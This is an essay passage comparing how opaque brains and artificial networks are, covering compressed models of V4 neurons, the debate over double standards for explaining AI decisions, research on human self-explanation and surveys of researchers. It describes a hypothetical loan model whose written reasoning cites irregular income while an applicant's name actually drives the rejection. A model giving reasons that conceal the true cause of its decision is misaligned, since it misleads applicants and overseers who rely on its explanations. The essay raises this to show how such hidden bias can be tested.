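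The proposal assumes that networks are easier to study than brains. If it took just as long to work out how the network does a task, neuroscientists might as well study the animal. Crook and Kästner's research plan therefore makes sense only if the equal-opacity claim is false, at least for the networks they want to use. Chirimuuta's argument does not depend on whether that claim is true.

### When an accurate model has the wrong mechanism

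Besides opacity, another obstacle is that a network can predict well without working the way the brain does. Both of the small networks would perfectly predict a neuron that fires when exactly one of two lights is on, but at most one of them can have the neuron's mechanism. A neuroscientist who fully understood both networks would still not know which one, if either, has it.

Serre and Pavlick describe a test of this problem in physics, where the right answer is known. Researchers trained networks on simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws. The networks predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related problems, which suggests they had not learned the laws. Centaur is a network that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. It sometimes did well without any information about the task, apparently by using patterns in the sequence of choices, which can't be how people make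 their decisions.

The mouse model that Serre and Pavlick discuss has done somewhat better. Researchers trained it only on the activity of neurons, but its weights also contain information about their types, shapes and connections. Serre and Pavlick think this is still far from showing how the cortex computes anything.

Vision networks also tend to recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Researchers discovered this by testing networks and people on the same pictures, without knowing how either worked inside. They can therefore show that an opaque model is a bad match for the brain, but to establish that a model has the right mechanism, they have to know what its mechanism is.

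### What a network can explain without being transparent

How much a network has to reveal depends on the kind of explanation that neuroscientists want. Thompson distinguishes several.

A **mechanistic explanation** describes the physical parts of a system and how they produce what it does. Under one widely discussed standard, the parts of the model must correspond to parts of the brain. Chirimuuta's networks fail this standard because the scientists used them only to find a function and never meant their units to stand for cells. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) proposes a broader standard in response to the worry that network models do not help us understand the brain. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) summarises this standard as allowing a model to leave out details and not have exactly the same structure as the brain. Its example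 is a network with many layers that models the visual pathway for recognising objects.

This partly answers Chirimuuta, but it applies to different networks from the ones she discusses. Researchers then also need to say which details a model may omit, because if they can dismiss every mismatch as a harmless abstraction, almost any accurate network will count as an explanation.

A **functional explanation** breaks an ability into simpler steps, as one might explain a factory by describing what each worker on the assembly line does. The steps don't have to match particular brain cells, but researchers have to know what the steps are. A network they can't analyse therefore doesn't provide this kind of explanation.

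A **minimal-model explanation** shows why systems made of different parts behave alike. For example, neurons with different molecules in their membranes can respond to an electric current in the same way, and one simple equation shows which of their differences don't matter. Gao and Ganguli's proposal to look for features that many networks share could lead to such explanations.

Researchers can also explain a system by how it came about. For example, to find out why the brain has neurons that respond most strongly to certain shapes, they can train networks on several tasks and see which task produces similar units. If only the networks that learn to recognise objects develop such units, the neurons probably help with recognising objects. Researchers can make this comparison without knowing how any of the networks works.

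An opaque network can help explain why the brain has certain neurons, even if it can't show how those neurons work. The evidence is indirect, because evolution may have reached the same result in a different way. Serre and Pavlick stress that brains developed under biological limits that networks don't have, so networks won't necessarily become more like brains as they get bigger and more accurate.

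### Shrinking a model of the visual cortex

To explain how neurons function, researchers need a network that predicts well and whose parts they can examine. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) recommends using large predictive models to inform models that people can reason about, but not as the main source of explanation. One approach is to train a large network and then compress it. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, tried this because networks that predicted the responses of V4 neurons used hundreds of filters (pattern detectors), too many to give a clear picture of any one neuron.

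For *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) recorded V4 neurons in macaques and trained a network on the responses, alternating between recording and training to improve it. The network had 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to a press release from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026), where Cowley works, the large models outperformed their competitors by more than 30%.

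The researchers then compressed the network into compact models with 5,000 times fewer parameters and comparable accuracy. The press release gives a smaller reduction, to about a thousandth of the size. By the researchers' figure, a compact model has about 12,000 parameters. Reading them at one per second would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, compared with nearly two years for the original network.

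At this size, the researchers could investigate how the models work. Models of different neurons begin with similar filters, which detect simple features such as edges and colours. Each model then combines the results in its own way to produce its neuron's preferences. By examining this step in a model of a neuron that responds to dots, the researchers worked out how the model detects them. They also compressed models of V1, the first visual area, and of IT, a later one involved in recognising objects.

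This is evidence against a strict trade-off between prediction and understanding. Chirimuuta expected a smaller network to be more intelligible but less powerful, yet most of the parameters here were unnecessary for predicting a neuron's activity. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, a study of human brain scans, found that compressed models predicted activity in some visual areas better than the full model did. But a model with 12,000 parameters is still much harder to understand than a formula with two, so Chirimuuta can be right that the old formulas are more intelligible.

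The compression also doesn't refute Lillicrap and Kording's argument that broad skills need long descriptions. A model that predicts one neuron's activity doesn't have to recognise balloons or store the fact that children hold them. Even if every neuron in V4 had a short description, a description of how they work together to recognise objects might still be very long.

In this case, a more accessible system helped researchers study a less accessible one. They can explain how the model detects dots because they could shrink the network and follow its calculations from the picture to the response. They can do neither with a living V4 neuron, and the circuit that detects dots in the monkey is still unknown. For this neuron at least, they understand the artificial system better than the biological one, contrary to the strong version of the equal-opacity claim.

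But to explain the monkey's neuron, researchers still have to show that the compact model can stand in for the large one, and the large one for the neuron. The compact model may differ from the large one on unfamiliar pictures, as the simplified networks of Friedman and colleagues did on unfamiliar strings of brackets. Researchers can check this on a computer with as many pictures as they like. The large model may also arrive at its responses differently from the neuron, and tests on the network alone can't rule that out.

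Cowley and colleagues therefore present their account of dot detection as a testable hypothesis about the circuit in V4. Researchers could test it by finding the cells that provide input to the dot neuron, silencing some, and checking whether the neuron's responses change as the model predicts. This experiment takes moments in the compact model, but in a monkey the researchers would first have to find the cells.

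## Whether people explain their own decisions any better than AI systems do

Philosophers who call people and AI systems "equally opaque" are mostly comparing decisions, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused, and an account of how a V4 neuron detects dots would not tell her. These philosophers can accept that artificial networks are easier to take apart than brains and still claim that people explain their own decisions no more reliably than machines do.

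### The double standard argument

Rules for AI sometimes demand more explanation from a machine than anyone demands from an official. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, call this a double standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. AI systems that decide opaquely are at least as transparent as people who make decisions.
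2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that these systems be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to demand this.

The conclusion follows from steps 1 and 2, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Hill's step 1 is a little stronger than the original, since the summary of the 2019 article says only that AI "fares little worse or better" than people in certain respects.

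Zerilli and colleagues support step 1 by describing how people decide. A lender may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search past cases for something to justify it. Committees make their members give reasons, but people don't always check whether those reasons are good. In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone push in if they added "because I have to make copies", which is no reason for that person to go first.

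For step 2, Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain behaviour by citing beliefs and desires, without describing machinery such as neurons. For example, Mary stays at home on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. They think a similar explanation should be enough from a machine. A car insurer's program might tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

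They support a right to an explanation. They also accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be fair if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They object to a stricter standard based on the belief that human decisions are more transparent.

Buckner (2021) blames that belief on a bias he calls anthropofabulation. He argues that critics compare networks with human thought but imagine that people weigh evidence calmly and see their own motives directly. As a result, they assume that someone who justifies a decision is also reporting what caused it.

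Patients with split brains show that the reason a person gives for an action can differ from its actual cause. Surgeons sometimes cut the connections between the two halves of the brain to reduce seizures. If an experimenter then shows only the right half an instruction to get up and walk, the patient gets up. The left half, which handles most language, has not received the instruction. When the experimenter asks why he got up, the patient may say that he wanted to get a Coke from the kitchen.

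Buckner also compares the pictures that feature visualisation produces for artificial and biological networks. For artificial networks, it has produced strange hybrids such as "pig-snails", which made the networks seem alien. It produced similarly strange pictures for a neuron in a living monkey.

He concludes that networks have no fundamental interpretability problem that human minds don't share. That conclusion is about the kind of problem they have and leaves open how often people or machines get their reasons wrong. The argument also needs evidence about people with an intact connection between the halves of their brains, as most people have.

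### Reasons people give afterwards

The usual evidence is a 1977 article by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. They changed one thing about a situation, measured whether the change affected people's responses, and asked the people whether it had. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes the article as perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but adds that nobody had built a research programme on it.

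| What people did | What the researchers varied | Actual effect | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings | Position on the table | They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most | Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered |
| 81 students gave the first answer they thought of, such as a brand of detergent | Word pairs they had memorised, such as "ocean-moon" | Expected answers, such as "Tide", rose from 10% to 20% | Almost nobody mentioned the word pairs |
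| Students rated a teacher's looks, mannerisms and accent | Whether he acted warmly or coldly | They found all three more attractive when he was warm | They denied that liking or disliking him had affected the ratings |
| Students rated a film | Noise from a power saw outside | None that the researchers could detect | 55% of those who heard the noise said it had lowered a rating |

In the teacher study, students who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect. They said that the teacher's looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

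These studies compare groups, so they seldom show which individuals were wrong about their reasons. The students gave the expected answers 10% of the time without the word pairs and 20% of the time with them, so about half of the expected answers from students given the pairs would probably have come up anyway. A student who said he named Tide because his mother used it may have been right.

Students who named the right cause may also have been guessing. When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. For each expected answer, the researchers compared the number of students who reported an influence with their own estimate of how many had been influenced. The number reporting an influence ranged from 0 to 244% of the estimate. At the high end, about 24 students reported an influence for every 10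 estimated to have been influenced.

People seem to explain their own reactions using general beliefs about what affects people. In one study, students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact. But 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same. An outsider could therefore have guessed most of what the readers reported about their own reactions.

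Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge limits to this evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. People were also sometimes right. An out-of-focus projector also made no difference to students' ratings of the film, and only 27% of the students said it had lowered a rating. Critics who reanalysed a related study by Nisbett and Bellows found clear evidence that people had some access to their own mental processes.

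*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to how sceptics have used the stocking experiment. It argues that they expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself. A shopper might know, for example, that she compared the pairs one by one and settled on the last, without knowing what inclined her to do it that way. The distinction may defend introspection against the sceptics, but it doesn't help the loan applicant much. If a bank clerk correctly remembers comparing incomes but has no idea that a foreign name put her off, her honest account leaves out the influence the applicant most needs to know about.

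### Explaining a choice nobody made

Psychologists in Sweden used a card trick to catch people giving false explanations for their choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

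People immediately noticed only 46 of 354 switches, or 13%. The total was no more than 26% even when it included every switch they later said they had noticed. They did no better when the two women looked very different. People with unlimited time to choose did somewhat better, but even with dissimilar faces they immediately noticed no more than 27% of switches.

Most people then explained the choice they hadn't made. Some gave reasons that could not have been true, such as a woman's dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Others gave reasons that referred to their original choice. One man holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many reasons were too general to fit one face better than the other. Judges who didn't know which explanations followed a switch rated those explanations as just as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest.

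The researchers call this failure to notice switches choice blindness, and it seems to be real rather than mere politeness. Johansson writes in *The Psychologist* that interviews afterwards confirmed that people had not simply been afraid to say something odd was going on. The effect also extends beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that shoppers who tasted jam or smelled tea noticed no more than a third of switches, and no more than half even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

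The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that confidence and detail are poor signs that an explanation is true, which should worry anyone who relies on an official's fluent account. People explained false choices just as they explained real ones, but this doesn't establish the radical reading the paper mentions, that people may make up most of their explanations of real choices too. A witness can be equally sure of a true memory and a false one and still be right about the true one. The experiment can't show how often people misexplain their real choices, because nobody knew why they had preferred the original faces. Choosing between strangers' photographs also matters much less to most people than deciding whom to hire and, unlike hiring, leaves no notes to check.

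### From "frequently" to "never"

The philosopher Uwe Peters thinks Zerilli and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from this kind of evidence. They write that people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives, then reject the claim that human decisions are more transparent than those of algorithms. Peters takes this to mean that human decisions are *never* more transparent, so he needs only some cases in which they are to refute it. Zerilli and colleagues might reply that they meant human decisions in general, which a few exceptions wouldn't refute.

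Peters looks for such cases in what people do after they give a reason. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant because he lacked experience. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. This gives her a motive to apply the reason from then on, so it can become an accurate guide to her later decisions even if it had nothing to do with the original one. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping.

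He finds support in follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments. When people who had defended a switched face saw the same pair again, they kept choosing the face they had defended over the one they had originally picked. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy statement and then told some of them, falsely, that they had supported the opposite view. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for that opposite view. The change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons.

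Many tools for explaining AI work differently. One program makes the decision, and a second, simpler program changes the inputs slightly and uses the resulting outputs to estimate which inputs matter. Peters imagines a program that uses ethnicity to predict which prisoners will reoffend. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the second program may identify age as the decisive factor. This explanation will predict many of the decisions correctly, but it is false, and it stays false until a programmer finds the mistake. A parole officer who wrongly gave age as her reason might start deciding by age, which would make her explanation true of later decisions.

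Engineers could force the decision program to follow its explanations. But if a short explanation determined every decision, they would no longer need the complicated program, and they would lose whatever accuracy it had added.

Mindshaping doesn't help someone who has already received a decision. If the recruiter turned the first applicant down because of his foreign name, the explanation he received is false even if she acts consistently with it afterwards. Peters accepts that nobody can change the cause of a past decision. The follow-up studies also show only that people kept to the choice they had defended, not that their stated reason had become the real one. Someone who had mentioned a woman's dark hair may have chosen her again for a different reason.

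Peters also argues that people seldom accuse one another of inconsistency, which suggests that they usually act consistently with the reasons they give. This is weak evidence when nobody can compare the decisions, and a rejected applicant doesn't normally see the other applications. The argument is more convincing for a judge who publishes her reasons, because lawyers will cite them to her in later cases.

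Finally, Peters argues that a decision can rest on good reasons even when it is opaque to the person who makes it. A doctor may have learned explicitly why certain symptoms matter, practised until she recognised them at a glance, and then forgotten the reasons. Peters admits that the same process can turn a prejudice into a habit.

When he wrote, Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. Researchers could do this without looking inside a brain or a network, by giving observers a recruiter's stated reasons and a program's stated reasons, asking them to predict the next hundred decisions of each, and counting the correct predictions. Until someone does this for a particular kind of decision, nobody can say whether people and AI systems are equally opaque in this respect or one is worse.

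### Treating people and machines differently anyway

Hill disputes step 2, not step 1. He argues that even if people and AI systems were equally transparent, we would have reason to demand more from AI, because what we can't see in people is more "stable, uniform, and safe". Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, whereas AI systems change quickly and their makers give them different data and goals. His most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would decide to do, whatever her hidden motives.

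His example of discrimination is closer to how AI is used now. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are biased too. Hill replies that we know roughly how people discriminate, whereas an AI system may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Even if people and AI systems explain their decisions equally poorly, it still makes sense to watch AI systems more closely, because their behavior is less familiar.

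Hill may overestimate how uniform people are, since an applicant's chances can depend on which official reads her file. But his argument requires only a difference in risk. If he is right, then even if people's decisions are as opaque as machines' decisions, that does not settle how much explanation the law should require from machines.

Two other philosophers, Günther and Kasirzadeh, defend a double standard with two arguments. They start from the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. In Dennett's terms, the plane's control system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. Explanations of the design matter for people too. We attribute some patients' involuntary swearing to a neurological disorder rather than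 a wish to insult anyone. But nobody can yet explain most human decisions this way, while engineers can often explain a machine's decisions and then change its design.

The example is less helpful for artificial networks than it seems, because nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows. Engineers had written the rules of the aircraft's control system by hand, so they could trace the mistake.

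Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is about this kind of network. An image network might recognise dogs partly by multiplying the brightness of one pixel by powers and roots of the brightness of several others. No ordinary belief corresponds to such a quantity, so an explanation in terms of beliefs would at best be an approximation, and nobody could check how close it was. They conclude that we have to explain the network's design instead. But a correct formula that nobody can interpret won't help a rejected applicant either. How often this problem arises also depends on what a network's units represent. If Cammarata's results hold up, people can describe all but a few of the units in the last layer of his retrained image network.

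An essay on Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, instead recommends that government agencies hold decisions made with AI to the standard of explanation that already applies to human decisions. The agency would send the applicant a letter giving its reasons in ordinary language and explaining how to appeal, and it would take full responsibility however it reached the decision. A court can use such a letter to judge whether the stated reasons are lawful, but it can't tell from the letter alone whether they are the real reasons.

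### Testing a lender for bias

Changing the facts of a case is often a better way to find out what influences a decision than asking for reasons, and machines have a large advantage here. Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that algorithms can be audited where people cannot, although Zerilli and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms have more potential for transparency than people.

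Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's program treats women worse than men. She takes 1,000 loan applications the program has already decided, changes only the sex on each, and runs them again. She finds that 40 decisions change. If the program always gives the same answer to the same application, she knows which 40 applicants' decisions depended on their sex.

The auditor can't do this with a loan officer, who would remember the first application when she saw the second. The auditor could instead put male names on 500 randomly chosen applications and female names on the other 500. If the officer approves 310 of the men and 290 of the women, the gap is four percentage points, which chance alone would often produce. Even if many more applications gave a clearer result, the auditor would know only that sex had mattered on average. Like Nisbett and Wilson with the stockings, she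 couldn't say which decisions it had changed.

The auditor knows that sex mattered but not how, so Zerilli and colleagues might answer that she has explained very little. But whether sex mattered is often exactly the legal question, and if the officer is unaware of her bias, even a sincere account of her reasons will not reveal that it did.

The test can miss some discrimination, because a program that never receives an applicant's sex can still discriminate through something correlated with it, such as occupation or a break in employment. The auditor can vary these too, but only if she thinks of them. Hill's worry about new forms of discrimination applies here, because an unfamiliar system may rely on a combination of facts that no auditor would try. An auditor can test far more combinations on a program than on a person, and if she has the weights, she can also look for them inside the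 program. But she has these advantages only if the lender lets her run the program.

### Explanations that people like

If human decisions are so hard to check, people may trust official explanations partly because they overestimate how well they understand other people. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) think so, and The Psychologist quotes their conclusion that we hold algorithms to higher standards than the less accurate humans "that we delude ourselves to understand", which may be impractical and even harmful.

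The magazine points out that much depends on the words "less accurate". We have good reason to trust an algorithm that outperforms officials, even if nobody understands it, but someone first has to show that it does so in hiring, medicine or sentencing. The illusion, if it is real, explains only why people feel less need to question an official. Even if that is a bad reason for a double standard, the double standard could still be justified, since Hill and others may have better reasons for it.

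An explanation can also satisfy people without being true. Buckner describes a system that Ehsan and colleagues built in 2018 for *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. They recorded what human players said about their moves, then trained a program to attach similar remarks to a network's moves. The remarks had no direct causal connection to the network's choices, but people preferred the robot that made them to one that only announced its moves. They least liked a third robot that reported the numbers the network had calculated, although those numbers were probably the most accurate of the three explanations.

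The designers of a loan program could thus please its customers by making its explanations less accurate. Peters adds that people trust a human-sounding reason partly because they expect the speaker to stand by it. People would therefore trust a machine that can't stand by its reasons more than they should.

### Models that write out their reasons first

Peters's contrast depends on one program making the decision and another explaining it. But many language models now write out a line of reasoning and then an answer, and they produce each new word from all the text before it. The written reasons are therefore part of the input to the answer and can affect it.

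Such a model resembles a person who thinks aloud. Buckner notes that what people say while working on a problem can show what they are attending to, and is quite different from a rationalisation produced afterwards. With a model, researchers can also edit the written reasoning. Suppose the model writes that an applicant's income covers the repayments 1.5 times, and then recommends the loan. A researcher can change 1.5 to 0.8 and let the model continue from there. If it now refuses the loan, the reason mattered. If it still recommends the loan, the reason probably had little effect on the recommendation.

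But even a written reason that affects the answer can leave out the underlying cause. Suppose the researcher restores the original text and changes only the applicant's name. The model now writes that her income is too irregular and rejects the loan. If he deletes the remark about irregular income, the model approves the loan again. The written reason led to the rejection, but the name led the model to write that reason, and the name appears nowhere in its reasoning. Someone who read only the written reasoning would not learn of the bias, just as someone who heard only the shoppers' explanations would not learn what had influenced their choice of stockings.

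Because models often choose their words partly at random, the researcher should run each version many times. If the model approves the application in 80 of 100 runs with one name and 60 of 100 with the other, the name probably matters. He can do this for a single application, but nobody can do it with a single decision by a loan officer. If he has the model's weights, he can also compare its written reasons with what happens inside the model. Anthropic's researchers did this with attribution graphs when they found that features for rhyming words were already active before Claude wrote its line.

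So Peters's contrast no longer holds within one conversation. A model that has written "the applicant lacks experience" may well apply that reason to the next applicant, if the earlier text is still in its context. A new conversation starts with the same weights but without that text, unless the developer saves it or uses it for further training. The people in Strandberg's experiment, by contrast, still held their new attitudes a week later without reminders. Contradicting itself also doesn't embarrass the model, although it may embarrass the developer, who can then train the model to be more consistent.

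Asking a model to explain an answer it has already given raises the original problem again. Its explanation may draw only on the text of the conversation, which another model could read just as well. Researchers can test this with a version of the card trick. They replace the model's answer with the opposite one, ask why it gave that answer, and see whether it defends the replacement. They can also ask the model and a second model to predict how the first would answer a hundred new questions. If the first model predicts its own answers no better than the second does, its explanations give no evidence that it has special access to the causes of its answers. Similarly, the students who had read about the messy crib knew no more about its effect than the students who hadn't.

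## What researchers in the three fields say

There is no good evidence that neuroscientists, computer scientists or philosophers generally accept the equal-opacity claim. Many of them say that large networks are poorly understood, and many neuroscientists say the same about brains. Far fewer say that the two are equally opaque, and remarks that sound like this often concern only one difficulty that networks and brains share. Some researchers who know networks well say that networks are easier to study than brains.

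### What would show that a field agrees

The best evidence would be a survey in which a large, representative sample of researchers compared how opaque brains and artificial neural networks are. No such survey of neuroscientists, AI researchers or philosophers is known, though one may exist.

A survey would have to ask researchers whether networks or brains are harder to understand, and in what respect. Separate questions about each wouldn't show whether researchers think the two are equally opaque. Suppose 80 out of 100 neuroscientists agree that large networks are black boxes, and 80 agree that brains are. At least 60 must have agreed with both statements, and so accept something like the weak version. But they might all also think that brains are far harder to understand.

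The wording of a survey question would matter too. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers in two ways when machines would be able to outperform people at everything. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about every task, but only by 2116 when it was about every occupation, although occupations consist of tasks. The gap was still 56 years when the team repeated the survey in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. So "Are networks and brains equally opaque?" and "Will we understand networks before brains?" might well produce opposite majorities. A careful survey would put each question to a different half of the sample.

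A joint statement by many leading researchers would also be evidence, and something similar exists on a related subject. In 2019, Lindsay, Kriegeskorte, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many computational neuroscientists published a paper arguing that scientists should begin to explain the brain by its architecture and learning rules instead of its fine biological detail, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* Lillicrap and Kording made a similar recommendation. But agreement on how to explain brains doesn't show that researchers consider networks equally opaque.

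Someone could also randomly sample several hundred recent papers that compare networks with brains and count how many assert each version of the claim. A person would have to read them, because a search for "black box" would also find papers that reject the comparison. For example, Crook and Kästner mention in their abstract the worry that neuroscientists are "trading one black box for another", but call such worries unfounded.

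### The nearest survey result

The closest available figure comes from an October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. They asked AI researchers whether users of "typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028" will be able to "know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". They explained that this meant the AI "correctly explains its internal decision-making process in a way humans can understand", whether or not the decision is correct.

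Of the 912 people who answered, only 20% thought the chance was better than even. The median answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability of 10–40%. The survey group's web page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives a fuller breakdown, but its percentages add up to only 80, so the paper's figures are safer to use.

The researchers emailed people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Each person received only some of the questions, and 912 answered this one, so chance alone would normally shift the 20% by no more than about three percentage points. The 85% who didn't reply are a bigger worry, because they may hold different opinions. For example, people with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as people on the list overall.

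The question concerns only AI, so the answers can't settle how AI compares with humans. Two respondents who disagree about the equal-opacity claim could both tick "unlikely". One might think that a loan officer's explanation is no more reliable than a machine's, while the other thinks that loan officers usually know and give their real reasons. To make the comparison, the researchers would also have had to ask whether applicants in 2028 will be able to know a loan officer's true reasons, defining "true reasons" in the same way.

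The question also concerns what users can learn from an AI's account of itself. Someone could expect that account to be unreliable and still expect researchers with access to the weights to work out what happened, as Anthropic's researchers did with the rhyming couplet. Two respondents who answer the question differently might therefore still agree that networks are easier to analyze than brains.

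Grace and colleagues also asked each of about 650 people how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". The median answer was an even chance. The change from "typical" systems to "at least some" may account for part of the difference, so we can't say how much improvement respondents expected over the fifteen years. But the typical respondent didn't regard the problem as hopeless. In addition, 70% of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. The survey's examples of such research included making machine learning easier for people to interpret, but also policy research and work on long-term risks, so this is weak evidence about interpretability.

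The December 2024 survey was published in September 2026 and analyzed 1,580 respondents. Portfolio covers its forecasts and the respondents' worries about AI, but doesn't mention a question about true reasons. The answers from October 2023 are therefore the latest known, and they predate the Golden Gate Bridge feature, attribution graphs and the recent work on single units. Researchers at the leading AI companies have the fullest access to the largest networks. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks these researchers are probably underrepresented, because their companies now publish less at the conferences and journals used to find respondents.

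### Neuroscience

In a news report about neuroscience, The Transmitter describes networks that model vision as "often as opaque as the brain itself". This is the journalist's own remark, and it is the recent one that comes closest to the strong version. The journalist adds that researchers can get at a network's units directly, because the units are only variables in a machine. The journalist doesn't address which system people are likely to understand first, but this greater access is a reason to expect that it will be the network.

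The report describes a workshop on AI at New York University in March 2023, which about a hundred researchers attended. Lindsay proposed there merging the study of brains and artificial networks into a single field called "neural systems understanding". She said neuroscience would probably benefit most, because after more than a century it still has no overall theory of how brains work. In her opinion, her own field "is not delivering". Lindsay had already written in 2022 that people are equally ignorant of the algorithms in brains and trained networks, so she clearly accepts the weak version. She also wrote that networks are much easier to observe and alter than brains.

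Her own research relies on that difference. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother neurons", cells that fire only at the sight of one particular person or thing. Lindsay's team found units in an image network that fired only for certain objects. They traced how information flowed through the network and found that these units had nothing to do with its overall ability to recognise things. Researchers can find such a cell in a brain much more easily than they can trace what the rest of the brain does with its signal.

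Katharina Dobs, a psychology researcher in Giessen, used a network to study why human brains have areas that respond more to faces than to other things. People may be born with these areas or develop them by looking at a lot of faces. Dobs and her colleagues trained a network of more than 100 million adjustable numbers to recognise 450 kinds of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities, without building in anything special for faces. Silencing some of its units harmed only face recognition, and silencing others harmed only object recognition. The researchers concluded that experience was enough to produce the separation.

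As a check, they also trained a network to classify food. They expected it to have no separate units for food, because nobody had found a food area in the human visual cortex, but the network had some. According to The Transmitter, other teams have since found areas specialised for food in people's brains. The network's units didn't show how those areas work, but they suggested where to look. Dobs controlled everything the network had seen and silenced whichever parts she liked, a method that makes sense only to someone who thinks networks are easier to experiment on than people.

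Researchers can observe more of an artificial network than of a brain, and the difference is even greater for language than for vision. They can study a cat's visual cortex in detail, but no animal has language areas like a person's. For language, they have to rely on brain scans and on electrodes implanted in patients with epilepsy. A neuroscientist who says that networks are as opaque as brains therefore needs to say which ability she means.

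In *Trading places*, The Transmitter asked eight neuroscientists whether prediction can replace explanation in neuroscience, whether mapping circuits is an adequate way to explain artificial networks, and whether it is an adequate way to explain brains. None of the questions was about which system is harder to understand. A neuroscientist could think that circuit mapping is inadequate for both and still think that networks are much easier to explain, because the method could fall slightly short for networks and fail completely for brains. Even if all eight gave the same answers, that would not show that they accept the strong version, and eight people are too few to represent a field.

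The essay itself comes closer to taking a position. Its author writes that explanation in machine learning "inevitably runs into the same problems" as explanation in neuroscience. "Inevitably" suggests the in-principle version, but the essay doesn't compare how serious the problems are in each field, and researchers in the two fields may have very different tools for dealing with them.

A neuroscientist's blog post about the 2026 meeting of Cosyne, a large annual conference on computational neuroscience, supports the weak version, though one phrase in it could be mistaken for the strong one. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), the blogger observes that brains and artificial networks both spread information over many units, which makes understanding them "a pain, equally". "Equally" refers only to this shared obstacle. A few lines later, the blogger agrees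 that language models are easier to study, because researchers have far more access to them.

The blogger also describes a four-hour conference tutorial on comparing two sets of brain signals. The speaker, Alex Williams, said that the best method depends on the data and the question. If neuroscientists still debate how to compare one recording with another, they have no basis for saying that brains and networks are equally opaque.

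### Computer science

Amodei wrote in 2025 that people don't understand their own AI creations. His claim is only half of the weak version, which also says that brains aren't well understood. Computer scientists often make claims like his, and readers who already think of the brain as mysterious may add the other half themselves. Guest and colleagues, who object to such talk about engineered systems, would not accept even the claim about AI.

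According to the blog post *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told neuroscientists in his opening keynote at Cosyne in Lisbon that language models are easier to study than brains. He also said that if people can't figure out language models, they probably can't figure out brains either. Olah asked the organisers not to post the talk online, so both statements are paraphrased from notes the blogger took during it.

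Olah had already compared his work with neuroscience in 2021, when he listed his advantages over neuroscientists. His keynote extended the comparison to language models, which have far more distinct units than the image networks he was writing about then. He also presented work on patterns of activation that correspond to emotions such as joy and anger. Anthropic's researchers could change the model's behavior by turning these patterns up or down. They looked for a lasting emotional state in the model's activity and found no evidence of one. The patterns reflected whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text.

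Olah's statement about language models and brains contradicts the in-principle version, but it doesn't mean that language models are easy to understand or that anyone will succeed in understanding them. His inference about brains is less secure than his comparison. It holds if networks are easier to understand than brains in every way that matters. Someone who thinks the layout of brain regions makes brains easier to explain could reply that researchers might fail with language models because the models lack one. The blogger concludes more cautiously that failure with language models wouldn't "bode well" for understanding the brain.

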